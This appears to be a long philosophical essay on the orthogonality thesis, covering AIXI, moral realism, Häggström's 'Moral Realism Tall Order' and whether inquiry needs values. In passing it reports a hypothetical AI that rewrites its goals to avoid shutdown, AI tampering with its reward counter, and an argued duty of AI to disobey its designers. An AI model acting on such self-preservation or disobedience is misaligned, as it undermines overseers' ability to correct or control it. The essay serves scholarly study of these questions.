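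The mathematics allows rewards for anything, as long as a program could compute them. Armstrong therefore argues that AIXI could be rewarded for any goal that someone can measure, such as one point for each paperclip, and would pursue it better than anything else could. He also suggests the example of a computer outside the universe that predicts the whole course of events and advises an obedient agent inside. The advice would be just as good whatever measurable goal the agent had.

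### What AIXI leaves open

The obvious problem is that nobody could build AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls AIXI's incomputability its major drawback, meaning that no program could carry out its calculations, however fast the computer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even "limit computable", which means that no program could keep guessing what AIXI would do and always eventually settle on the right answer. A program could do this for a version of AIXI that is very slightly less than optimal.

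Armstrong replies that computable variants exist, such as AIXItl, which limits computing time to t and program length to l. Hutter proved that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits. However, Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI as the limits rise, so it is not simply AIXI with less computing power. Leike also denies that AIXI is objectively the best agent, because its behavior depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that with a perverse enough choice of language, AIXI becomes dogmatic, starting out nearly certain that it is in one particular world. Whether AIXI is the best agent matters less here, since the orthogonality thesis requires only very good agents with a wide range of goals.

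It is also doubtful that AIXI has a wide range of goals. The rule that assigns reward is part of AIXI's environment, so rewarding AIXI for stamps instead of paperclips changes the environment but not the agent. You could say that its one final goal is reward in both cases. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AIXItl, which can have goals about a reward signal or something else in its sense data but could not, without a lot of redesign, have the goal of making huge diamonds out in the world. A machine of this kind might learn to tamper with the device that counts paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider a machine like that and conclude that people were mistaken about its goal, which was a high number on the counter.

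Yudkowsky replies that the thesis requires only one suitable design for each goal, so it doesn't matter if some designs are inflexible. He adds that there are formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that would pursue any given goal, including goals about the outside world.

A deeper problem is that AIXI isn't part of the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player. Many critics of the thesis think a highly intelligent mind would examine its goals and discard the silly ones. AIXI can't rewrite itself, so it isn't evidence against that view.

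Yudkowsky concedes that the simplest formulas leave this possibility open. He points to later work on agents that can reason about their own programs and keep their goals, all of which lets the designer choose the goal. As of early 2017, the best of these agents needed computing time that grew doubly exponentially (roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ) with the size of the statements they considered. So a critic who accepts these designs has to claim that someone could make them efficient for protecting people but never for making paperclips, which would be strange, though not inconceivable. Wyeth and Hutter are also more cautious about a relative of AIXI that can reason about agents like itself, because it still has unlimited computing power and they don't know how it would handle repeated self-improvement.

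AIXI gives fair support to the bare possibility claim and very little to any claim about machines that could run in our universe. A consistent description of an agent is good evidence that the agent is logically possible, even if, as with AIXI, its designer separated knowledge from goals from the start. One might object that this built-in separation keeps AIXI from proving anything, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the same objection to classical decision theory in general, but the description is still consistent.

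### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

To extend the argument from AIXI to real machines, Armstrong imagines a super-agent like AIXI that is asked to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the super-agent's goal. If it succeeds, the machine it designs is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not. But we need a reason to think it would succeed. If no efficient machine could want paperclips for their own sake, even the super-agent could not design one.

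Armstrong's case really depends on how implausible he can make that failure look. If the thesis is false, there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. He draws out what this would mean:

- A being with that goal and unlimited time, intelligence and resources could not design such an algorithm.
- A human society could not do it either, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive.
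- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not achieve it.

He thinks the last claim conflicts with everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to believe that a determined society couldn't make a lot of paperclips. But if people make paperclips because someone has threatened to destroy their society if they don't, making paperclips is only an instrumental goal. Critics of the thesis can accept that intelligent agents can pursue silly goals for pay or out of fear.

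Armstrong's ingenious answer is to put the threatener and the victim into the same machine. One part only checks whether there are more paperclips, and punishes or erases the other part if there aren't. The other part is intelligent and wants above all to survive. The whole machine reliably makes paperclips, so by his definition paperclips are its goal. Someone with a richer idea of final goals could say that the machine contains a frightened mind that doesn't care about paperclips. This objection seems right to me as a point about final goals, but it doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

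The argument from Oracles is better. An Oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a certain policy would lead to. An Oracle could be connected to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The second AI would ask the Oracle which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, then take that option. Together they would act as a superintelligence with the same goal. Anyone who denies that such a superintelligence is possible must apparently either deny that Oracles are possible or explain why an Oracle would stop working when a paperclip maximizer asked the questions.

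This argument avoids moral realism, but it still assumes that finding things out can be separated from wanting things. Leike's thesis supports this separation by describing learning as a passive process that "does not require a goal". An Oracle with limited time would still have to decide which questions to investigate and which evidence to trust. If it could decide only by using values that rule out paperclip-making, Armstrong's combination would fail. So he can ignore the is-ought gap and non-factualism, but not every dispute about value-free inquiry.

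Armstrong makes a weaker claim about machines that people could actually build. He distinguishes convergence, the view that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, from incompleteness, the view that there are large categories of goals they could not have. Incompleteness would contradict his thesis, and he admits that his arguments against it are weaker. Convergence looks much less likely than incompleteness, because designers who suspected it would do everything they could to prevent it.

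### Weak and strong forms

Whether an agent can keep a goal may also depend on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of the thesis. In the strong form, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. In the weak form, each such pairing need only be possible in some environment or other. (This differs from Yudkowsky's distinction, which is about whether the agent would need a special defect.)

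They illustrate the difference with a story about a paperclip maximizer that has reached human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it could do so safely. So it changes its own final goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later makes its program easier to read so that people can see that the change is real. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if it were switched off. A less intelligent machine wouldn't have thought of this, so in this case the machine's goal depends on its intelligence.

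Miller and colleagues think a machine is likely to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. If many equally powerful machines compete, they might start with quite different goals and all end up with nearly the same one, whichever best helps them survive.

As Miller and colleagues say, these cases count only against the strong form. A machine far more powerful than anything around it doesn't need to reassure anyone, so it can keep making paperclips as its goal. Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible, so it is much closer to the weak form. But the strong form matters for predicting what goals real AI systems will have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people often defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown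 that it is likely.

### Four combinations

If the thesis and the fact-value distinction are logically independent, there should be a coherent position for each of the four combinations, and there seems to be:

| | Accepts the orthogonality thesis | Rejects the orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the distinction** | Hume's heirs | Someone who thinks values aren't facts, but that minds can only be built with certain goals |
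| **Rejects the distinction** | Naturalist moral realists who are externalists | Moral realists who think moral knowledge compels |

Hume's followers can easily accept the orthogonality thesis. They accept the is-ought gap and the Humean theory of motivation, and many also accept non-factualism. They need not accept value-free inquiry, although Ayer did. According to non-factualists, there are no moral facts for a paperclip maximizer to miss. According to the Humean theory of motivation, no belief could change what the maximizer wants unless it already had a suitable desire.

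The naturalist realists Richard Boyd, David Brink and, in his early work, Peter Railton held that moral facts are natural facts, of the same general kind as facts about health. Boyd thought of goodness as a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to sustain one another. Finding out that child labor is wrong would then be a little like finding out that it stunts growth.

These philosophers had to deal with what Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, calls the motivation argument. According to this argument, moral judgments necessarily motivate and beliefs alone never do, so moral judgments are not beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could state facts. Externalists deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. The philosopher Nick Zangwill, for example, holds that there is "no internal connection between moral judgements and motivation". On this view,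 most people who think that cruelty is wrong want to avoid it because of what people are like, and a machine could know that cruelty is wrong as it knows the boiling point of water, without being motivated by that knowledge.

Combining moral realism with externalism is not eccentric. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 45 percent accepted or leaned towards externalism, slightly more than favored internalism. Dung also thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists.

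However, non-factualism is the only strand that naturalists of this kind clearly reject. They can keep the is-ought gap, since nobody can show by logic alone that goodness is a natural property, or that water is H₂O. They can also keep the Humean theory. Rejecting all four strands at once would be a harder test. Suppose also that someone validly derives an "ought" from an "is", that some moral beliefs motivate people without the help of a desire, and that nobody can establish facts without judging some hypotheses to be better than others. A machine might still want paperclips so much that its moral beliefs made little difference, or it might be unable to form moral beliefs. AIXI prefers simple hypotheses. If that preference is a value judgment, AIXI constantly relies on one, and it will still work for any reward.

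*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a philosopher's reply to a paper by Timothy Williamson, grants that there may be mind-independent truths about what we ought to do. But it argues that any "ought" has a rival, "ought-twin", that recommends something else, and that someone who knows exactly what each recommends must still decide which to follow. If so, a realist has another way to keep the thesis, because a superintelligence could know every truth about what it ought to do and still have to decide whether to do it.

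One can also coherently accept the distinction and reject the thesis. Someone might agree with Ayer that moral judgments state no facts, and with Hume about motivation and the is-ought gap, yet think that only a few goals can survive in a powerful mind. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that, when a powerful but limited AI reflects on itself, the only goals that stay stable may be those about its own sense data, because it can't adequately check any others when it retrains itself. That might exclude caring about people, but for reasons unrelated to whether caring about people is good. Christiano didn't think this was the most likely outcome. To contradict Bostrom, one would have to claim that the excluded goals are impossible for any highly intelligent mind, not just hard to instill or keep.

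The realist who thinks that moral knowledge compels us to act on it rejects non-factualism, as Boyd and Brink do, but also rejects the Humean theory, at least for moral beliefs. Such a realist could still accept the is-ought gap and think that scientists can do their work without value judgments. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not make a superintelligence good. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Brink could accept the first condition and deny the second, which is why he can believe that paperclip maximizers are possible and this realist can't.

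## The view that objective moral facts would defeat the thesis

A realist who thinks that moral knowledge compels action can argue against the orthogonality thesis that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is worth pursuing and then pursue it. Non-factualism about value would block this argument, because there would be no moral facts to find out. So non-factualism seems to be the part of the fact-value distinction that the thesis is most likely to depend on.

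The critic needs moral realism for this argument, not just the rejection of non-factualism. Someone who rejects non-factualism could still think that moral judgments are all false, like statements about which witch cursed the cow. They could also think that "stealing is wrong" reports only the speaker's dislike of stealing, a report that may be true but gives a machine no reason to share the dislike.

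### A mind that can do mathematics

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues roughly as follows:

1. There are objective moral facts, for instance that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not.
2. A mind far more intelligent than any human would discover these facts.
3. A fully rational mind that saw that something was not worth pursuing would stop pursuing it.
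4. So a sufficiently intelligent and rational paperclip maximizer would stop making paperclips.

He supports the second step by comparing moral facts with mathematics. To take over the world, a machine would need to know calculus, and it would surely also know that nobody can be a married bachelor. People don't learn such truths by observation. If a machine can reach them by reasoning, he thinks, it can reach moral facts the same way. He adds that humans evolved to reproduce, yet they have used their general ability to reason to see that some of their instincts are unreliable.

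Bentham's Bulldog mainly relies on the example of Derek Parfit's imagined man, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would rather suffer terribly on a Tuesday than have the mildest pain on any other day. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that anyone fully rational would see that the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a machine could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use any of it to question its own goal. Aaronson acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it's trivial.

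Bentham's Bulldog is about as cautious. He puts the probability of moral realism at 85 percent, but he finds the objections strong enough that his credence in the orthogonality thesis is still near 50 percent. He gives AI about an 8 percent chance of ending humanity.

(At one point he raises the 85 percent to 92.5. If realism is false, he argues, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by betting on it. He gives this wager even odds of being sound and so sets aside half of the remaining 15 percent. The wager might be a reason to act as if realism were true, but it can't make realism more likely, and a paperclip maximizer would be just as possible in a world where nothing mattered.)

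### His replies to objections

The obvious objection is that we can easily imagine a brilliant machine that only wants paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can also imagine a brilliant mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, yet we still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. This is a good point about what to expect, but in making it Bentham's Bulldog concedes the thesis as Bostrom states it. A brilliant mind that rejects evolution is unlikely but possible, and Bostrom claims only that the paperclip maximizer is possible.

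He gives two answers to Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough desire could override whatever the machine learns. The first is that engineers can't write desires directly into a modern AI system, because they have to train it and take what develops. The second is that even a mind with a strong aversion to everything but paperclips would realize, once it felt pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips. The first answer concerns what engineers can do, but the thesis is about which minds are possible. The second repeats the third step of his argument without supporting it.

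One objection is that the machine might not be conscious, and so would never feel pleasure. He replies that a machine able to destroy the world might have to be conscious, or might work out the value of pleasure without feeling any. It might also try to become conscious, as we might want to try something that every alien we met recommended. But we would be curious because we already want good things, whereas a paperclip maximizer would evaluate the experience by how many paperclips it would lead to.

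Intelligent psychopaths seem to be counterexamples. He replies that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that people often fail to do what they have most reason to do, whereas a fully rational machine would not. Intelligent people also disagree about other philosophical questions, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't settle them. That seems right, and it makes psychopaths rather weak evidence about superintelligence.

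Parfit's example supports the argument less well than it first appears to, because Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs. The man knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a convention. If he is irrational, it isn't because he is bad at finding things out in any ordinary sense. A realist could say that he has missed one further fact, that his Tuesday pains give him a reason to care now, but the example doesn't show that more intelligence would reveal that fact to him.

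*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, avoids claims about perfect rationality by arguing from tendencies. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is normally both a good reason and a motive not to do it, so the post concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It concedes in footnotes that the argument doesn't work against Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, on which some possible agent pursues paperclips, and that a strong externalist could reject the step about motives.

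One reader also objected that chaining several tendencies together doesn't make the conclusion likely. Taller people tend to weigh more, and people who weigh more tend to have more body fat, but it doesn't follow that a very tall person is likely to be fat.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for three conditions that must all hold for an argument from objective moral facts to defeat the orthogonality thesis: moral realism is true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and knowing that truth compels the agent to act on it.

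(He calls the second condition "moral cognitivism", a name that philosophers normally use for the view that moral judgments state facts.)

The argument fails if any one of the three is false. To illustrate the case where there is no objective morality, Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. But these would be facts like any others, and the machine would keep trying to win at Go.

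Suppose instead that there is an objective morality but that intelligence isn't enough to find it, perhaps because finding it also takes a good upbringing or the ability to feel pity. Then a paperclip maximizer might be a mind that would have followed the moral truth if it had learned it. Or suppose the machine can learn the moral truth but isn't compelled by it. Then it is the machine externalists describe, which knows that cruelty is wrong and is unmoved.

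Ordinary moral internalism doesn't establish the third condition, because the Tall Order requires moral knowledge to always override competing motives. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily comes with "at least a minimal motivation". A machine with a minimal motive to spare people could still turn them into paperclips. Dung adds that many internalists hold a weaker view, for instance that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

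The Tall Order requires all three conditions to hold, so someone can find each one plausible and still doubt that all three do. If you are 80 percent sure of the first, 80 percent sure of the second given the first, and 80 percent sure of the third given the other two, you should be only about 51 percent sure of the Tall Order.

If the Tall Order is true, one common defense of the thesis fails. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, its final goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is what the critic denies.

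But even the Tall Order might not refute Bostrom's own thesis. Häggström remarks on how benign the universe would be if its laws of nature guaranteed that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive for the good. Such a guarantee would cover only the minds that those laws allow, while Bostrom's claim is about logical possibility. Refuting it would require that knowing the good entail pursuing it for every conceivable mind, as being a bachelor entails being unmarried. Internalists usually claim some necessary link between the two, so this requirement isn't hopeless, but evidence about how humans happen to develop couldn't meet it.

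The Tall Order would not make superintelligence safe either. Suppose the true morality requires only maximizing pleasure. Human brains are probably a poor way of turning matter into pleasure, so a superintelligence that knew this morality and acted on it would replace us with something better at it. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe goes to maximizing pleasure and people keep the Milky Way, but if the Tall Order is true, we would be in no position to insist on it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us would be objectively good, we shouldn't try to prevent it.

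Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order but can't rule it out. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from superintelligence somewhat but doesn't remove it.

### Whether moral truths can be learned as mathematical ones are

Many realists would say that the second condition is the easy one to meet, because if there are moral facts, a mind that can do everything else should be able to find them.

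One reader of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* answered by comparing moral principles to Euclid's axioms. It seems obvious that two lines parallel to a third are parallel to each other, but nobody can prove this from Euclid's other axioms, and it is false in some consistent geometries. A mind that didn't start by assuming that suffering is bad might likewise arrive at a consistent morality that we would find appalling.

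A realist can reply that mathematicians also start from axioms they can't prove, and most of us still think they discover truths. Perhaps reasoning can show us that some starting points are correct, as well as making our beliefs consistent. But mathematical mistakes tend to have practical consequences. A machine that got its calculus wrong would design factories that broke down, so whatever makes it better at producing paperclips also pushes it towards the truth about calculus. A mistaken belief that suffering doesn't matter wouldn't make its factories run any worse. Moral mistakes can hurt human beings, who live in groups and do badly if nobody will cooperate with them. So the fact that evolved creatures came to have moral beliefs gives us little reason to expect intelligent machines in general to have them.

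Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives another reason to doubt that a mind good at discovering facts would be equally good at discovering values. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, an AI trained on incomplete and partly false text could in principle fill the gaps and correct the errors by working out what fits.

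Queloz takes an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x. If you know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column.

Truths about value may conflict with one another. According to value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, there are many separate values, some inevitably conflict, and no common measure settles the conflicts. If two of your beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, so you know to look for a mistake. But you might owe a dying man both kindness and the truth about his son. If you choose kindness, you may go on regretting the lie, and the regret isn't a sign that you made an error. If the pluralists are right, conflict is weaker evidence of error in ethics, and a machine that finds errors by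 looking for conflicts might discard a true belief because it clashes with another true one.

This argument is compatible with moral realism, since a realist can hold that there are many moral truths and that they don't form a system. The argument does count against the second condition of the Tall Order, though not decisively. Pluralism is controversial, and utilitarians would expect moral truths to be quite orderly. Queloz also claims only that values would be harder for language models to learn than facts, and a superintelligence might still learn them. Most importantly, a machine can stop turning people into paperclips without knowing how to weigh honesty against kindness. It needs to know that people matter more than paperclips, and hardly any pluralist would call that a difficult case.

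### What metaethicists believe

The first and third conditions at least have respectable relatives in philosophy. The 2020 PhilPapers figures that Dung reports for metaethicists are, in full:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Share of metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism | 65.35% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
| | Other | 11.40% |
| Do moral judgments necessarily motivate? | Internalism | 41.18% |
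| | Externalism | 44.80% |
| | Other | 16.74% |

The survey included no question about whether people can know moral truths, but Dung reports that skepticism about such knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates.

The shares for realism and internalism are consistent with anything from about 7 to about 41 percent of metaethicists accepting both. Multiplying the shares gives about 27 percent, but that would be correct only if realists were no more likely than other metaethicists to accept externalism, which Dung doubts. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers 931 philosophers who took the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If the same correlation held among the metaethicists of 2020, roughly 22 percent of them would be both realists and internalists.

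The survey question also didn't specify how strong the motivation had to be. Presumably, fewer philosophers would accept a form of internalism on which the motivation from moral knowledge always overrides other motives.

### A few stable goals

Häggström credits Armstrong with the observation that the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order are two extremes with many possibilities between them. A superintelligence that sometimes reflects on its final goal and changes it would trace a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such paths can end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, they all end at the goal that objective morality prescribes. But there might instead be five possible endpoints, or five hundred, or even none if the machine never stops changing its goal.

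If there were only a few stable goals, the machine's first goal would determine which of them it reached through reflection. Engineers could not expect a superintelligence to keep just any goal they chose, but they could try to learn which of the stable goals were good for people and give the machine a first goal that would lead to one of those.

This could happen whether or not there are moral facts, as in Christiano's suggestion about goals that concern a machine's own sense data. But moral realism could also lead to several endpoints. Häggström mentions that the true morality might leave some ties for agents to break as they like. If pluralists are right, choices without a single correct answer may be common, and of two superintelligences that knew every truth about value, one might devote itself to knowledge and the other to justice, though neither would make paperclips.

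Whether a short list of stable goals would refute Bostrom depends on how long his thesis requires an agent to keep a goal. A superintelligence that wants paperclips, then gives them up after some thought, still had that goal while it was superintelligent. The same is true of the maximizer that Bentham's Bulldog expects to reason its way out of its goal. A critic can deny that such a mind existed even briefly only by saying that a mind isn't highly intelligent until it has reflected on its goals and corrected them.

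### Moral realism as a route to alignment

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) treats moral realism more as a source of hope for "natural alignment" than as a refutation of anything. Natural alignment means that an AI system comes to share human moral values without anyone forcing it to. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial could all arrive at them, just as they would all accept a correct proof. She gives this only "a decent chance", because nobody knows what the moral truths are or exactly how people or machines would discover them.

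Sekatskaya also describes a route that doesn't require moral realism. Any social species probably needs a rule against killing members of its own group, just as sharks and dolphins both need streamlined bodies. Machines might come to accept similar rules for similar reasons, as long as they and the agents around them both benefit from cooperating. This would be a case of Armstrong's intermediate possibility.

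Sekatskaya does not accept the third condition of the Tall Order. Recognizing an obligation, she writes, is different from being compelled to fulfil it. We can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and we deserve praise for keeping them only because we could have broken them. Likewise, an AI system that was a free agent could know that it ought to spare people, yet make paperclips anyway. So although Sekatskaya relies on the same comparison with mathematics as Bentham's Bulldog, her view of what free and intelligent agents might well choose is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

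Natural alignment might also disappoint the people who hoped for it. Sekatskaya thinks a machine would have a duty to disobey its designers if it discovered that the values they had given it conflicted with the true ones. She expects one such conflict to be about the machine itself, which its designers treat as a tool even though it may by then be a moral agent.

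## Whether facts can be found without value judgments

A realist who expects a superintelligence to discover moral facts usually assumes that it will also discover ordinary ones, such as how steel bends and what people will pay for it. Some philosophers think that nobody can establish even these ordinary facts without making value judgments. If they are right, any machine that is good at finding things out already has values of some sort. Yudkowsky's argument, according to which a paperclip maximizer only has to answer factual questions, would then need to be revised.

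Even if finding facts required value judgments, it would not follow that the orthogonality thesis is false. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know how much arsenic kills a man. If toxicology requires certain values, both must have them, yet they still want opposite things for the patient. To refute the thesis, a critic has to show that finding facts requires values that a paperclip maximizer could not have.

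### Simplicity and coherence

Suppose a factory has made a thousand paperclips a day for a hundred days. One theory is that it makes a thousand every day. Another is that it makes a thousand a day for a hundred days and then switches to teapots. The factory's records fit both theories equally well. Nearly everyone would choose the first, because it is simpler and fits better with what we believe about other factories.

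Philosophers use the term "epistemic values" for simplicity, coherence and similar standards that guide what we believe. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and argued that scientists who accept all five may weigh them differently and so choose different theories. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that calling a theory simple or coherent means making a judgment about how people ought to reason. The logical positivist Rudolf Carnap spent years trying to replace such judgments with a mechanical procedure for choosing hypotheses, but didn't succeed.

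Putnam objects to a fact-value dichotomy, a division that is supposed to sort every judgment into one class or the other, but he accepts distinguishing facts from values when it is useful. W. V. Quine had described our inherited beliefs as a fabric "black with fact and white with convention", in which the two cannot be separated. The economist Vivian Walsh added that the fabric might also be "red with values", and Putnam agrees.

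Bergström answers that values can affect which claims scientists accept without affecting which claims are true, as in his example of smoking and cancer. He adds that a child can tell it is raining without knowing anything about scientific practice. He also quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who held that justifying factual beliefs is a normative matter but that this "does not turn factual beliefs into normative judgments".

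This is a good defense of the distinction between factual and evaluative statements, but it does little to support the orthogonality thesis, which is about agents. An agent has to learn the facts, so what leads it to accept a claim matters, not just what makes the claim true. If a machine could learn that smoking causes cancer only by valuing coherence, it would have to value coherence, even though smoking would cause cancer whether or not anyone valued coherence.

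One reply is that a paperclip maximizer could value coherence and simplicity as means, because simple theories tend to predict well and good predictions lead to more paperclips. But Putnam takes from the philosopher Roderick Firth a reason to think that their usefulness can't be the only reason to rely on them. We can't count how often the simpler of two theories turned out to be true, because we judge which is true partly by their simplicity and coherence. Even the claim that scientists have predicted better than preachers or party officials is a hypothesis about the past, which we believe because of records we trust by the same standards. Putnam still thinks this circular justification is good enough for most of us.

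A machine that started with no way of weighing hypotheses could not learn from experience that simplicity is useful. Even if it had seen simple theories succeed a hundred times, "simple theories always succeed" and "simple theories succeed a hundred times and then fail" would fit its experience equally well. A machine therefore has to start by favoring some hypotheses over others, before it has any reason to think that doing so will help it make paperclips.

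Using simplicity to weigh hypotheses still doesn't make it one of an agent's final goals, because an agent can apply a standard without trying to bring anything about. A scientist who loves elegant theories for their own sake might give up a week's pay for one about beetles. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't give up a single paperclip for that theory unless it would probably help replace the paperclip, but it would still rely on simplicity to predict tomorrow's supply of wire. AIXI relies on simplicity in the same way, whatever its rewards are for.

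If this is wrong, and every highly intelligent mind must care about good theories for their own sake, then no such mind could have paperclips as its only final goal, and Bostrom's "more or less" would have to cover one more exception. People would be no safer, because a machine that wanted both paperclips and a complete theory of the universe might take us apart to build telescopes as well as paperclips.

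Putnam also holds that epistemic and ethical values are "in the same boat" when it comes to objectivity. A critic of the thesis might argue from this that if an intelligent mind has to recognize that it ought to prefer coherent theories, it should also recognize that it ought not to be cruel. One answer, the same as for calculus and morality, is that a machine would make fewer paperclips if it disregarded coherence, but might make just as many if it disregarded cruelty. Putnam himself allows that epistemic values serve a concern with describing the world correctly, and that justice and compassion serve other concerns. He may be right that all these values are objective, but a machine needs only the epistemic ones to make predictions.

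### How sure an agent has to be

Defenders of value-free inquiry have generally accepted that values guide the choice of what to study, since that choice comes before the inquiry starts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter the inquiry itself. He reasoned that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We need to be more sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

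The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk, and a little arithmetic makes the argument precise. Say that an agent gives a hypothesis the probability p. If it accepts the hypothesis and is wrong, it pays a cost A. If it rejects the hypothesis and is wrong, it pays a cost R. Being right costs nothing. On average, accepting then costs (1 − p) × A and rejecting costs p × R, so accepting is cheaper when

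p > A / (A + R)

A hospital and a paperclip maximizer's factory might both consider the hypothesis that a cleaning fluid's fumes are harmless. If the hospital wrongly accepts the hypothesis, patients may die. If it wrongly rejects it, it has to buy a different fluid. If the factory wrongly accepts the hypothesis, it loses a few workers, whom it can replace, but if it wrongly rejects it, its machines stand idle for a day.

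| | Cost of wrongly accepting | Cost of wrongly rejecting | Accepts above | At probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | Rejects |
| Paperclip factory | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Accepts |

The hospital and the factory have the same evidence and agree that the fluid is 95 percent likely to be harmless, yet one treats it as dangerous and the other as safe, and neither has reasoned badly.

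Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from examples of this kind. Suppose a scientist is testing a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the batch, at least one of them may get the wrong answer. Jeffrey argued that scientists should therefore report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. The doctor and the vet can then combine the probabilities with their own judgments of how bad each mistake would be.

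Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and someone has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the fact that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probabilities attached.

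The difficulty seems less serious for a machine than for a scientist writing a report. A gambler can be willing to bet at nineteen to one without having any opinion about what odds he is willing to bet at. Similarly, a machine can have a degree of belief and act on it without accepting any statement about that degree of belief. AIXI, for example, only updates its probabilities and calculates expected rewards, without ever accepting that it is in a particular world.

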